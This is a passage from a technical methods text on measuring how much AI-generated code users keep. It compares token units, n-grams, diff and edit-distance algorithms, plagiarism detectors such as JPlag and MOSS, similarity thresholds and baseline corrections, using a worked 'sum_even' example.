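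Some researchers instead keep the names and remove some of the other tokens. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) examined whether code from Bing CoPilot and Gemini matched code on the web pages that the assistants linked to. Their clone detector didn't distinguish Type-1 from Type-2 clones, so it could report code that had the same structure but quite different names, and was therefore unlikely to be the source. To address this, they added a textual comparison that drops reserved words and separators but keeps names and literals.

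Counting only names and numbers is sensible when names are distinctive, but it makes the comparison worse in the `sum_even` example. P's user-side share is 9/12 = 0.75 and Q's is 8/9 = 0.89, so Q, who wrote the code independently, appears to have copied more. The exercise supplied `sum_even` and `nums`, `n` is a conventional name for a number, and P changed `total`, the only name the assistant really chose.

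### Longer runs of tokens

Comparing *n*-grams instead of single tokens takes some of the token order into account. The formulas stay the same, except that *t* now stands for an *n*-gram and a text of *L* tokens has *L* − *n* + 1 of them. Broder developed this approach in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* to find near-duplicate web pages, and tested it on over 30 million of them. Broder calls an *n*-gram a "shingle" and Jaccard similarity "resemblance", and defines the "containment" of one text in another as the share of the first text's shingles that also occur in the second. The containment of the final code in the AI output is therefore a user-side share.

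Broder points out that a resemblance of 100% with single tokens shows only that one text is a rearrangement of the other. Rearranged texts can still match when pairs of adjacent tokens are compared, since (a, c, a, b, a) and (a, b, a, c, a) contain the same pairs. A larger *n* allows fewer such matches but makes the measure more sensitive to small edits, because each changed token affects up to *n* shingles.

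Both effects are visible in the user-side shares for P and Q, counting repetitions and ignoring line breaks:

| *n* | P, who copied | Q, who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23/26 = 0.88 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| 2 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| 3 | 17/24 = 0.71 | 10/19 = 0.53 |
| 5 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 4/17 = 0.24 |
| 7 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0/15 = 0 |
| 10 | 5/17 = 0.29 | 0/12 = 0 |

The longest runs Q shares with A are the signature and `if n % 2 == 0`, at six tokens each. At *n* = 7, none of Q's code matches, and the gap between the two programmers' scores is widest. But one renamed variable has reduced P's score to 0.40, so it would be badly wrong to read that score as "40% of this code came from the AI".

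In a longer program, if a user changes a fraction *e* of the tokens at random positions, the expected share of *n*-grams that survive is roughly (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If the user changes one token in ten, that share is 73% for *n* = 3, 35% for *n* = 10 and 12% for *n* = 20. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves more *n*-grams intact.

Two changes reduce the damage. The first is to count the tokens that lie in a matching run, as the appendix version of Jo and Raghavan's rule does, instead of counting *n*-grams. P then scores 0.54 at *n* = 7, because 14 of its 26 tokens lie in such a run, and Q still scores zero. The second is to replace names with placeholders before forming the *n*-grams. P then scores 1.0 at every *n*, and Q still scores zero at *n* = 7.

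This solution is incomplete because it works partly by chance: Q happened to choose a different construction. A third programmer who wrote the same loop by hand with other variable names would also score 1.0. No choice of unit can distinguish that programmer from P, so researchers still need to estimate the baseline overlap. Discarding common patterns in advance is a partial remedy. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) describes CrystalBLEU, a metric that removes the most frequent *n*-grams in a collection of code before it computes similarity.

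The minimum length of a match has a similar effect to *n*. Bifolco and colleagues ignored clones shorter than 20 tokens, about five lines on average, and report that earlier studies used minimums between 20 and 50. P's longest unchanged run is 14 tokens if names are kept, so a detector with a 20-token minimum would find no copying. Replacing the names with placeholders makes all 26 tokens a single match.

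This kind of fragility may affect a result about how much AI code programmers keep. Davalos and Zhang report that only 13.7% of accepted autocomplete suggestions remained intact at the end of the task and that programmers discarded 62.2%. In a separate dataset of stories and essays, 92.8% of AI-inserted characters remained. Davalos and Zhang could trace individual characters in the prose, but for code they calculated the fraction of a suggestion's 20-character runs that were still present after normalization.

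If P's function were one of those suggestions, tracing characters would show that over 80% of it survived. The 20-character measure would give 27% if normalization reduced each stretch of whitespace to one space, or 7% if it removed all whitespace. Depending on the threshold for "discarded", the measure could count code as discarded when a user had kept it and renamed a variable. Davalos and Zhang say that the two measures are not numerically equivalent. Programmers may well rework AI text more than writers do, but it is hard to judge from these figures how much more.

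### Why the two denominators diverge

The user-side and output-side shares have the same numerator, *M*, so dividing one by the other leaves

user-side share / output-side share = |A| / |F|,

the length of the AI output divided by the length of the final code, whatever the user copied.

Suppose the assistant had followed A with tests and a second version of the function, making its answer 260 tokens long, and P had pasted only A. If nothing in the extra material matches P's code, the user-side share is still 23/26 = 0.88, but the output-side share is 23/260 = 0.09.

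Order-free counts are even less reliable when the lengths differ this much. If the tests in a longer answer contain `sum` and another pair of brackets anywhere, Q's leftover tokens are matched and the user-side share reaches 21/21. An output-side share has the same problem when the final code is a large file, since nearly any large Python file contains three colons and a few uses of `n`. Chance matches like these are much less likely with longer *n*-grams.

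Jaccard similarity avoids a choice of denominator but doesn't solve the problem, because it can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. A user who copies a tenth of a long answer word for word and adds nothing scores roughly 0.1, but a user who wrote a program as long as the answer and with little in common with it might get the same score.

Clone detectors often divide by the length of the longer text, which gives the smaller of the two shares. *CC2Vec* (2024) works through two Java methods that do the same job and have 19 tokens in common. The longer has 38, so the similarity is 19/38 = 0.5, below the default threshold of 0.7 that SourcererCC uses to report a clone. By the same calculation, A and Q's version score 18/26 = 0.69 and just miss the threshold. But SourcererCC counts only keywords, literals and names as tokens, according to *A Study of Potential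 Code Borrowing and License Violations in Java Projects* (2020). On that definition the score is 13/17 = 0.76, and Q's independent solution would pass as a clone of A. (In practice the tool might skip functions this small. The Java study set a minimum of 19 tokens.)

The names of machine translation metrics don't show which text is the denominator. BLEU is based on precision, the share of a candidate text's *n*-grams that occur in a reference text, and ROUGE measures recall, the share of the reference's *n*-grams that occur in the candidate. If the final code is the candidate and the AI output is the reference, precision is the user-side share and recall is the output-side share; swapping the texts reverses this. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) explains that a full BLEU score is basically a product of the precisions for several values of *n*,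 often with a penalty for short texts. The full score is therefore not a share of either text.

The two shares can also be correlated. In their JavaScript experiment, Li and colleagues calculated each share twice, once by matching exact lines and once with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and comments. A single statistical factor accounted for 82.55% of the variation in the four scores, so they combined the scores into one. This probably worked because the participants' solutions and the AI's were both short. Combining the scores would be risky with chat logs, where an answer may be many times longer than the code the user takes from it.

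Merging several measures into one score also makes the score harder to interpret. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, calculates three overlap measures between a submission and each chatbot reply and keeps the largest value. Two people with the same score may have got it from different measures.

### Choosing a unit for the question

The best units for detecting pasted code are long runs of lexer tokens with names kept, or exact lines after removing anything the task supplied. Both miss edited copies, but a match is relatively hard to explain as coincidence. If users may have disguised or tidied up copied code, long *n*-grams with names replaced by placeholders work better. Measuring overlap both with names and with placeholders is more informative than using either alone. P's 7-gram share is 0.40 with names and 1.0 with placeholders, which points to a renamed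 copy. Low scores on both measures suggest either independent work or heavy rewriting.

Counting characters suits questions about the volume of text, such as how much typing the assistant saved, because long names take longer to type than short ones. This works best with a log that records where each character came from. To study whether users adopt an assistant's vocabulary or style, researchers should compare names separately, after excluding those that the exercise or library required.

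A teacher can use the user-side share to measure how much of a submission came from an assistant, while a company needs the output-side share to measure how much of an assistant's output its developers find worth keeping. Either share means little to another researcher without the tokenizer, the normalization steps, the value of *n* and the denominator. For P's one renamed variable, the user-side shares calculated here range from 0.29 to 1.0.

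## Matching code with diffs, edit distance and plagiarism detectors

When token order was ignored, P, who pasted the assistant's `sum_even` and renamed a variable, had a user-side share of 0.88, while Q, who wrote a different version without AI, had 0.86. Diffs, edit distances and plagiarism detectors separate P from Q better because they only count tokens that match in the same order or in unbroken runs. But each method misses some matches after certain edits, so whether edited code counts as copied can depend on the method.

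### Longest common subsequence and line diffs

A common subsequence is a series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with other tokens in between. To find the length of the longest one (the LCS), a program fills in a table. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the LCS length for the first *i* tokens of the AI output and the first *j* tokens of the final code, with *L* = 0 when either is empty. If token *i* of the output equals token *j* of the final code,

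*L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1,

and otherwise

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(*L*(*i* − 1, *j*), *L*(*i*, *j* − 1)).

The last entry is the number of matched tokens, *M*. For the assistant's function A, the matches form these blocks:

| Programmer | Matched blocks | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| P | `def sum_even(nums):` (6 tokens), `= 0 for n in nums: if n % 2 == 0:` (14), `+= n return` (3) | 23 |
| Q | `def sum_even(nums):` (6), `for n in nums` (4), `if n % 2 == 0` (6) | 16 |

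Q has two fewer matches than in the order-free count, because Q's `return` comes too early and one `n` comes before the `for`. Q's user-side share falls to 16/21 = 0.76, while P's stays at 23/26 = 0.88.

Many tools instead report a single similarity score, 2*M* divided by the combined length of the two texts. The score is 46/52 = 0.88 for P and 32/47 = 0.68 for Q. It is the harmonic mean of the user-side and output-side shares, so it is low whenever either share is low. Part of the wider gap between P and Q therefore exists only because Q's function is shorter than A.

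Line diff tools, such as `diff` and `git diff`, apply the same idea to whole lines. They find a long common subsequence of lines and report every other line as deleted or added. P's renamed variable therefore appears as three deleted lines and three added ones.

Like an order-free count, an LCS can pick up chance matches in a large file, because the tokens it matches may lie far apart.

### Ratcliff-Obershelp matching in Python's difflib

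Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing sequences, reduces scattered matches by looking for unbroken blocks. Its algorithm resembles one that Ratcliff and Obershelp published in the 1980s:

1. Find the longest unbroken block that occurs in both texts. If several are equally long, take the one that starts earliest in the first text.
2. Do the same with whatever lies to the left of the block in both texts, and separately with whatever lies to the right.
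3. When nothing more matches, add up the lengths of the blocks to get *M* and return 2*M*/*T*, where *T* is the combined length of the texts.

For P, the algorithm takes the 14-token block first, then the signature to its left and `+= n return` to its right. For Q, the signature and `if n % 2 == 0` tie at six tokens, so the algorithm takes the signature and then finds the other two blocks to its right. The totals are again 23 and 16, but the algorithm can find fewer matches than an LCS would, because an early choice can rule out later ones.

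This is why the result can depend on which text comes first. In an example from Python's documentation, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in that order and 0.5 when swapped. The words share no pair of adjacent letters, so every matching block is a single letter. When "tide" comes first, the algorithm matches the *t*, which is the last letter of "diet", so there is nothing to its right left to match. When "diet" comes first, it matches the *d* and can still match the *e*. The LCS has length two in either order.

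A shortcut that difflib uses by default causes a larger distortion. If the second text has at least 200 items, difflib treats any item that makes up more than about 1% of it as junk. Junk can extend a match but generally cannot start one. In code, junk includes brackets, colons and common variable names.

Suppose, as a contrived example, that an assistant writes ten functions that are identical to A except for their names, and a user copies all ten and changes only their names. Of the 260 tokens, 250 are unchanged, so the ratio should be 0.96. But difflib treats every token except the function names as junk, and the function names no longer match. With the AI output as the first text, difflib matches only the opening `def` and returns 0.004.

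The newer documentation for Python's `difflib` warns that the shortcut checks only the second text. Comparing a 150-token answer with a 400-token file will therefore trigger it only when the file is second. Anyone calculating a copy ratio should turn it off by setting `autojunk=False`.

Programmers often give difflib two strings, and it then compares characters instead of tokens. With spaces and line breaks removed, P scores 98/116 = 0.84 and Q scores 74/112 = 0.66. Q's score includes a match between the `t` in `total` and the `t` in `return`. Strings also reach the 200-item limit much sooner. Two functions the length of A are enough to reach it, and difflib then treats most of the common letters as junk.

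### Levenshtein distance

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The table works much as it does for an LCS, except that each entry is now a cost:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min(*D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*),

where *c* is 0 if the two tokens are equal and 1 if they are not. In the first row and column, the cost is the number of tokens to insert or delete.

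Turning A into P's version takes three substitutions. Turning it into Q's takes 11 edits. Four replace `total = 0` with `return sum(n`, one deletes the colon after `nums`, and six replace everything after the condition with a closing bracket.

A raw edit distance is hard to interpret without the length of the texts. In *Quality evaluation of Tabby coding assistant using real source code snippets*, Borek and Nowak (2025) cut Python files off at various points, had an assistant complete them and compared the results with the originals. Over whole files, the edit distances were around 1,000, but the files in the collection ranged from 220 to 25,000 characters, so the same distance could be a small change to one file and a complete rewrite of another.

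The usual remedy is to divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. P then scores 1 − 3/26 = 0.88 and Q scores 1 − 11/26 = 0.58. Some tools divide by the combined length instead and count a substitution as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Under that rule, the score equals 2*M*/*T* for an LCS, so Q again scores 0.68. Two tools that both report a "Levenshtein ratio" may therefore give different scores for the same pair of texts.

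Normalising doesn't remove code that was already in both texts. Borek and Nowak also calculated difflib ratios, and found that whole-file scores were high and consistent largely because each completed file still began with part of the original. Scores for the generated fragments alone varied much more. Researchers who compare an assistant's edited copy of a file with the user's final file will have the same problem unless they compare only the parts that changed.

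### Moving a function

Suppose the assistant's answer contains A followed by a two-line helper:

```
def show(text):
    print(text)
```

The helper has 10 tokens, so the answer has 36. The user copies the whole answer and changes only the order, putting `show` above `sum_even`.

An LCS can match `sum_even` or `show`, but not both, because they have swapped places. It keeps the longer function, so *M* = 26 and the similarity is 52/72 = 0.72. difflib gets the same result because, once it has matched `sum_even`, `show` lies after the matched block in one text and before it in the other. A line diff reports two lines deleted at the bottom and two added at the top. Levenshtein distance counts the move twice, as ten deletions and ten insertions, which gives 1 − 20/36 = 0.44. All of these methods would do worse if the two functions were of equal length.

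Users of AI assistants presumably move code often, because the assistant's code is rarely in the order their file needs. Researchers can match moved code by comparing function by function or by using an algorithm that ignores each block's position.

### Greedy string tiling in JPlag

Michael Wise devised greedy string tiling for *YAP3*, an early plagiarism detector, because well-known algorithms had trouble with moved blocks. The best-known detector that uses it is JPlag, which Prechelt, Malpohl and Phlippsen (2000) describe in *JPlag*. After converting both programs to tokens, it works as follows:

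1. Find the longest run of unmarked tokens that occurs in both programs, wherever it is in each.
2. Mark those tokens in both programs, so that no token can match twice. The marked run is a "tile".
3. Repeat until no remaining run reaches the minimum match length, which is nine tokens by default.
4. Add up the lengths of the tiles to get *M* and return 2*M*/*T*.

Applied to lexer tokens, this matches `sum_even` as a 26-token tile and `show` as a 10-token tile, so the reordered file scores 1.0.

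JPlag itself uses coarser tokens. Its Java version drops comments, names and the values of constants, and by default ignores expressions other than assignments and method calls. A function like A has only about ten tokens, so adding one statement in the middle can leave no run of nine matching tokens and reduce the score to zero. A helper as short as `show` cannot match by itself.

Prechelt and colleagues publicly invited people to disguise someone else's program with little effort, and examined the results along with real student submissions to see which edits break matches. Renaming (44 programs), reformatting (48) and changing comments (30) never broke a match. Moving whole methods or variable declarations broke one in only 3 of 30 programs. Rewriting control structures, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, broke a match in all 35 programs where someone tried it, and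 adding or removing temporary variables did so in all 28.

Even so, JPlag detected most of the disguised programs, because few people made enough such edits throughout the program. That is sufficient for detecting plagiarism, where a copied pair only has to stand out from the rest. The edits are a bigger problem for a copy ratio, because every broken match lowers it. Maisch, Hagel and Bartel (2025) propose a more tolerant version that also matches tokens of sufficiently similar types, meant especially for submissions that students have disguised with AI.

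A study's result also depends on which JPlag score it reports. JPlag's *Match ranking*, a help page, describes the default as the average of the two programs' coverages, where coverage is the matched fraction of a program. This average differs from 2*M*/*T* when the programs have different lengths. If a user's program is the 26-token A, pasted unchanged from a 260-token answer, the coverages are 1.0 and 0.1. Their average is 0.55, but 2*M*/*T* is 52/286 = 0.18. The page also offers the maximum coverage, here 1.0, and recommends it for programs of very different sizes. Reporting the user-side or output-side share avoids this ambiguity.

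### Fingerprinting in MOSS

MOSS, a plagiarism detection service that has run since 1997, has to compare large batches of programs quickly, so it keeps only a sample of each one. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken explain the method in *Winnowing*:

1. Remove whatever should not affect the comparison, such as whitespace, and replace every variable name with the same symbol.
2. Take every run of *k* consecutive characters and convert it to a number, its hash.
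3. Slide a window over the list of hashes, *w* hashes at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. These are the program's fingerprints.
4. Look for fingerprints that also occur in other programs.

The smallest hash in one window is usually still the smallest in the next, so the method keeps few hashes. Schleimer and colleagues kept about 2% of the hashes from half a million web pages, using windows of 100 hashes. The method never reports a match shorter than *k*, and it always finds matches of length *w* + *k* − 1 or more.

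If names are kept in P's tokens, *k* = 5 and *w* = 4 would guarantee finding the 14-token block and would always miss the three-token one. Whether the six-token signature is found would depend on the hash values, because its length is between the limits of five and eight tokens.

Fingerprints don't depend on position, so moving a function affects only the runs that cross its edges. Starter code is also easy to exclude, because MOSS fingerprints it separately and discards any match with it. But a copy ratio usually involves only a few texts per user, so there is little reason to sample runs. Using every run avoids sampling uncertainty and gives the *n*-gram shares from the previous section.

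### Minimum match lengths and thresholds

A minimum match length decides which runs count at all. This is what greedy string tiling gives for P and Q, using lexer tokens with names kept:

| Minimum match length | P, who copied | Q, who did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

A minimum of nine tokens separates the programmers completely, but P's score then greatly underestimates how much P copied. An inserted statement can also lower the score. If a user pastes A unchanged and adds `print(n)` just after the `if` line, an LCS still matches all 26 of A's tokens, but tiling with a minimum of nine matches only the 21 before the insertion and misses the five after it.

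Prechelt and colleagues found that minimum match lengths between 7 and 11 worked well across their Java exercises. For MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues report that coincidental matches become common just below a certain *k*, which depends on the type of document, though they tested this only informally. Bifolco and colleagues, who used a minimum of 20, call the choice of minimum controversial. They preferred a low value because they were checking false positives by hand anyway, which a study that calculates thousands of ratios automatically does not do.

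Suppose a researcher counts a function as copied if its token-level difflib ratio is at least 0.7. P's function, at 0.88, counts as copied, and Q's, at 0.68, does not. But if P also renames `n` and `nums` throughout, only 18 tokens still match and the ratio drops to 36/52 = 0.69, so three renames are enough for a complete copy to fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would count P's function as copied again, but also Q's.

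The right similarity threshold depends on the task. In one exercise that Prechelt and colleagues used, students wrote an average of 43 lines to multiply two permutations. The researchers treated six of the 1,770 pairs of submissions as plagiarised. A threshold of 39% caught all six but also flagged 28 innocent pairs, while a threshold of 68% flagged no innocent pairs but missed five of the six. In an exercise on a clustering algorithm, no two submissions were more than 27% similar, so either threshold would have worked.

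Researchers can check a similarity threshold by reading examples on both sides of it. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to write 7,347 Java methods that already existed in public repositories, and scored how similar its answers were to the originals. They focused on scores above 0.7, reasoning that illegitimately reused code must have a lot in common with its source. To check this threshold, they read examples with scores from 0.45 to 0.95, and found that most of those above 0.7 looked suspicious and few below it did. They also reported the results in steps of 0.05, so readers can apply a stricter threshold.

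Colombo and colleagues used both JPlag and a character-level Levenshtein ratio. When the prompt contained only a method's signature and description, about 83% of methods had a JPlag similarity of zero, while the character ratios were somewhat higher. JPlag's minimum match length probably explains many of the zeros, since two methods can share many short fragments and still score zero if they share no run of nine tokens.

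### Matching ChatGPT conversations to commits

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ChatGPT* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2024) used difflib with a threshold to estimate how much ChatGPT code ends up in real projects. The data came from DevGPT, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations that developers had linked to on GitHub. The sample had 691 code changes with links from commits, 182 with links from pull requests (proposed changes that others review) and 69 with links from issues (bug reports and discussions).

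For each block of changed lines, they searched for the best-matching prompt and answer. They compared the lines before the change with the prompts, to see how much existing code the developer had given ChatGPT, and the lines after the change with the answers. They counted a line as inspiring ChatGPT, or inspired by it, if its character-level similarity ratio was at least 0.6.

Przymus and colleagues found that commits contained much more code matching ChatGPT's answers than the changes linked from pull requests and issues did. Most of those linked changes had little or no similarity to the conversation. The researchers conclude that developers used ChatGPT to write code for commits, whereas in pull requests and issues they used it mainly to support discussion. They also found that lines matching ChatGPT's answers were changed or removed sooner than other lines.

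The 0.6 threshold comes from Python's documentation, which offers it as a rule of thumb for close matches, not as a way to tell where a line of code came from. The same value is the default in a function that suggests similar words, where it is low enough to match "wheel" with "while".

To see what the threshold lets through, take a programmer R, who has no AI and happens to write the same loop as A, with `count` for `total` and `x` for `n`. Without indentation, the character-level ratios are:

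| AI's line | R's line | Ratio, AI's line first | Ratio, R's line first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `count = 0` | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| `for n in nums:` | `for x in nums:` | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| `if n % 2 == 0:` | `if x % 2 == 0:` | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| `total += n` | `count += x` | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| `return total` | `return count` | 0.67 | 0.75 |

With the signature included, four of R's six lines count as inspired by ChatGPT in one order, and all six do in the other. P copied the function, but only five of P's lines count in either order, because `s = 0` scores 0.57 against `total = 0`. Keeping the indentation adds matching spaces to every line except the signature, and then all of P's and R's lines pass. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves each programmer with three passing lines.

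This doesn't undermine the contrast between commits and discussions, which was large and used the same threshold for both, but the absolute amounts are much less certain. The prompts linked from commits were also long, typically about 700 tokens, which suggests that developers had pasted existing code. If ChatGPT repeated that code in its answer, lines the developer already had could count as inspired by ChatGPT.

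Wrongly labelled lines would probably reduce any measured difference in how long ChatGPT's code and other code last, rather than create one. Differences between projects are a more serious concern, because the commits came mostly from small, apparently personal projects, where code may change faster regardless of who wrote it. The data also include only developers who chose to link to their conversations.

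### How common edits affect each method

| Method | Rename a variable | Move a function | Reformat | Insert a statement | Rewrite the logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line diff | Loses every line with the name | Loses the moved lines | Loses the affected lines, unless it ignores spacing | Keeps the other lines | Loses most lines |
| LCS or difflib on tokens | Loses only the renamed tokens | Loses the moved function or the code it passed | No effect | Keeps the other tokens | Keeps scattered short matches |
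| Levenshtein on characters | Costs more for long names | Counts the move twice | Counts every changed space, unless removed first | Counts every added character | Keeps scattered short matches |
| Greedy string tiling (JPlag) | No effect | No effect, if the function reaches the minimum match length | No effect | Loses any piece left shorter than the minimum | Loses most matches, often all |
| Fingerprinting (MOSS) | No effect, if one symbol replaces all names | Loses only runs that cross the function's edges | No effect | Loses runs that cross the insertion | Loses most matches |

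## Estimating how much code would match without copying

Programmer Q never saw the assistant's `sum_even`, yet Q's version had a difflib similarity score of 0.68 with it. Programmer P, who pasted the assistant's function and renamed a variable, scored 0.88. To judge how much of P's score is due to copying, a researcher needs the baseline overlap, which is the match expected from people who did not see the AI output.

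### Why independent solutions match

Some of the overlap comes from the programming language. The paper that introduced *CrystalBLEU* notes that unrelated programs can share many *n*-grams because of verbose syntax and coding conventions.

Code can also match because of the task and the teaching. In *Choosing Code Segments to Exclude from Code Similarity Detection*, Simon, Karnalim and colleagues (2020) searched student submissions from 29 courses for code that many students would share without colluding. Some of it was compulsory, such as the header of a Java program's main method, and some was the obvious approach. For example, when asked to test whether three lines could form a triangle, most students checked every combination of sides, although comparing the longest side with the sum of the other two is enough. Students in advanced courses added methods that nobody had asked for, out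 of habit from earlier courses. One lecturer noticed students starting their loops at 0 instead of 1, and traced this to advice from teaching assistants.

Longer programs can also match without copying when they contain the same standard algorithm. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes two students whose programs scored around 60% in MOSS because both contained Tarjan's algorithm, a method for analyzing graphs. The students had used the algorithm in different ways.

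AI output probably matches human code for the same reasons, since language models learn from code that people wrote. *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (Wang, Akins and colleagues, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. Ten instructors and teaching assistants tried to pick out ChatGPT's answers from a set of 32 solutions to programming assignments. They were right 69% of the time, with a false positive rate of 22%. But AI and human code can be hard to tell apart without matching token for token, and newer models may write differently from ChatGPT 3.5.

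### How much independent solutions overlap

Near-identical solutions are common in very short exercises. *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs* (Pang and Vahid, 2023) examined five exercises from an introductory C++ course, using a checker that scores similarity from 0 to 10. On average, 687 pairs of students per exercise scored at least 9, and 65% of students belonged to at least one such pair (the abstract gives 52%). Pang and Vahid thought many of these matches were coincidental but could not tell which.

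They then added a small requirement to each exercise that students could meet in several ways. For example, a program that counted down from a number until its two digits matched now also had to print how far it had counted. In the next course, the average fell to 135 pairs and the share of students to 22%. Students who copied from each other would presumably still have matched, so the drop suggests that most of the earlier matches were coincidental.

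The first course's 329 students form nearly 54,000 pairs, so the 687 pairs that scored 9 or more are only about 1.3% of the total. Most students were in such a pair because each was compared with over 300 classmates. Choosing the closest of many AI outputs also makes a high score more likely, so if the observed score is the best of nine comparisons, each baseline score should also be the best of nine.

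Programs written independently for longer tasks can have little matching code. For *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel, 2010), students wrote a Java function that sorts email addresses into valid and invalid ones, while tutors watched to prevent copying between teams. The 109 programs that passed the tests had 8 to 55 statements. The more sensitive of two clone detectors, both run with unusually lenient settings, could process only 50 of the programs. It found some shared code in 9.7% of pairs and a nearly complete match in 0.8%.

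The detectors looked for matching stretches of about five statements or more, so they ignored the short fragments that independent programs tend to share. Counting single tokens would have found far more overlap in the same 109 programs. A baseline is therefore valid only for the task it comes from, and only if the researcher calculates it with the same tokenizer, normalization and matching method as the observed score.

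### Removing common *n*-grams

Researchers can also remove common code before comparing. The CrystalBLEU metric, for example, ignores the most frequent *n*-grams. Its developers recommend ignoring the top 500 and found that anything from 100 to 1,000 works well for Java and C++, according to *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which uses CrystalBLEU to evaluate AI-written driving simulations.

This helps detect plagiarism. In tests reported in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, CrystalBLEU was better than the plagiarism detector JPlag at ranking plagiarised pairs of Java programs above innocent ones. After the researchers removed comments, imports and extra spacing, it also beat Dolos, a newer detector.

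However, a score that produces a good ranking may still be a poor estimate of how much someone copied. The most frequent *n*-grams in a general collection of Python code might not include `n % 2 == 0`, which nearly everyone needs for `sum_even`. Counting *n*-grams in other solutions to the same exercise would identify it as common, but in such a small exercise, removing the common *n*-grams could remove almost the whole function, including whatever the user copied. For a copy ratio, it is usually clearer to keep the common code and measure how much of it unaided programmers share with the AI.

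### Three baselines, from weakest to strongest

The simplest baseline compares the AI output with code from people who solved the same task without AI. This controls for whatever makes all solutions alike, such as the language, the given signature and the obvious algorithm. A course can use submissions from before AI assistants existed, if the exercise and the teaching have not changed. But people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, unless the researcher assigns them at random. Having an assistant may also affect the similarity score in ways unrelated to copying. For instance, if AI users are more likely to finish the program, their code will look more like the AI's finished program even if they wrote it themselves.

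A stronger baseline uses people who had the same assistant but saw a different output. The researcher compares each AI output with the final code of other users who worked on the same task. This also controls for the general effects of having an assistant and for the kind of person who uses one. Subtracting this baseline leaves the extra match with the particular output that the user saw.

This baseline can fail because different users may receive nearly the same output. Wang and colleagues note that ChatGPT becomes more likely to repeat itself as requests accumulate, and that simpler questions lead to more uniform solutions. If two users receive almost identical functions and both paste them, each user's code will match the other's output as closely as it matches their own. The baseline then equals the observed score, and it looks as if neither user copied. Researchers should measure how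 similar the outputs are before using this baseline.

The strongest of the three is the same user's draft from before the AI helped, because it also controls for that person's approach, skill and preferred variable names. Li and colleagues collected such drafts but did not subtract their similarity from the final scores. The main weakness is that a draft may be unfinished. The user would have kept working on it without the AI, and the code would probably have become more similar to any other complete solution, including the AI's. A second group that revises its drafts without AI would show how much of the increase in similarity would happen anyway.

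The user-side share can also be misleading for unfinished drafts. A draft that contains only `def sum_even(nums):` has a user-side share of 100%, because all six of its tokens match the AI output. Its output-side share is 6/26, or 23%, which better reflects how little of the function the user has written.

### A baseline in a study of AI-assisted writing

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, used the first kind of baseline in an experiment on prose rather than code. The 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks: evaluating a character's decision and rewriting the ending from another character's point of view. Each participant had an AI suggestion for only one task. Welzel and Vincent varied the order of the tasks and which one came with the suggestion.

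Everyone who got help with a task saw the same suggestion. This let Welzel and Vincent compare every response with it, including those of participants who had never seen it. They call the scores of the unaided responses a "counterfactual baseline". They used four measures:

- Word overlap is the set Jaccard score, calculated on words.
- Structural similarity compares the words in their dictionary forms, labeled by part of speech.
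- Similarity of meaning compares numerical representations of the two texts from a language model.
- Sentiment match compares whether the sentences are positive, negative or neutral.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structural similarity | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment match | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

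People who had not seen the AI's suggestion scored 0.642, since they were writing about the same story. Without this baseline, the score of 0.676 among people who had seen it might look like strong evidence that the AI had shaped what they wrote. For word overlap, the unaided score was 86% of the score with AI.

Most of the increase came from the evaluation task, where the suggestion was a complete answer and word overlap rose from 0.104 to 0.128. In the rewriting task, where the suggestion was only an outline, overlap rose from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance. The tasks differed as well as the suggestions, so the experiment can't show which caused the larger increase. Welzel and Vincent also describe their tests as exploratory, and a *p*-value of 0.050 is weak evidence when four measures were tested.

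A small increase in word overlap doesn't mean the suggestions had little influence. Of the 47 participants, 37 said they used the suggestion, and 22 of those said it gave them direction, while only 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing.

Baselines for code are probably much higher. The unaided writers had a word overlap of 0.093 with the AI, whereas Q's set Jaccard score, the same measure applied to code tokens, was 0.79.

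### Correcting a score for the baseline

Suppose a user copies a fraction *c* of their code from the AI, and this part matches perfectly. The user writes the rest independently, and it matches at the baseline rate *b*. The observed score is then

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*b*,

and solving for *c* gives

*c* = (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

The corrected score is 0 when the observed score equals the baseline and 1 when the match is perfect. The kappa statistic, which measures agreement between two raters, corrects for chance in the same way.

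For example, with P's score of 0.885 and Q's 0.681 as the only baseline, the corrected score is (0.885 − 0.681)/(1 − 0.681) = 0.64. This underestimates how much P copied, because P copied the whole function. The formula assumes that copied code matches perfectly, but P's renamed variable broke some of the matches. Replacing names with placeholders before the comparison would raise both *s* and the corrected score to 1.

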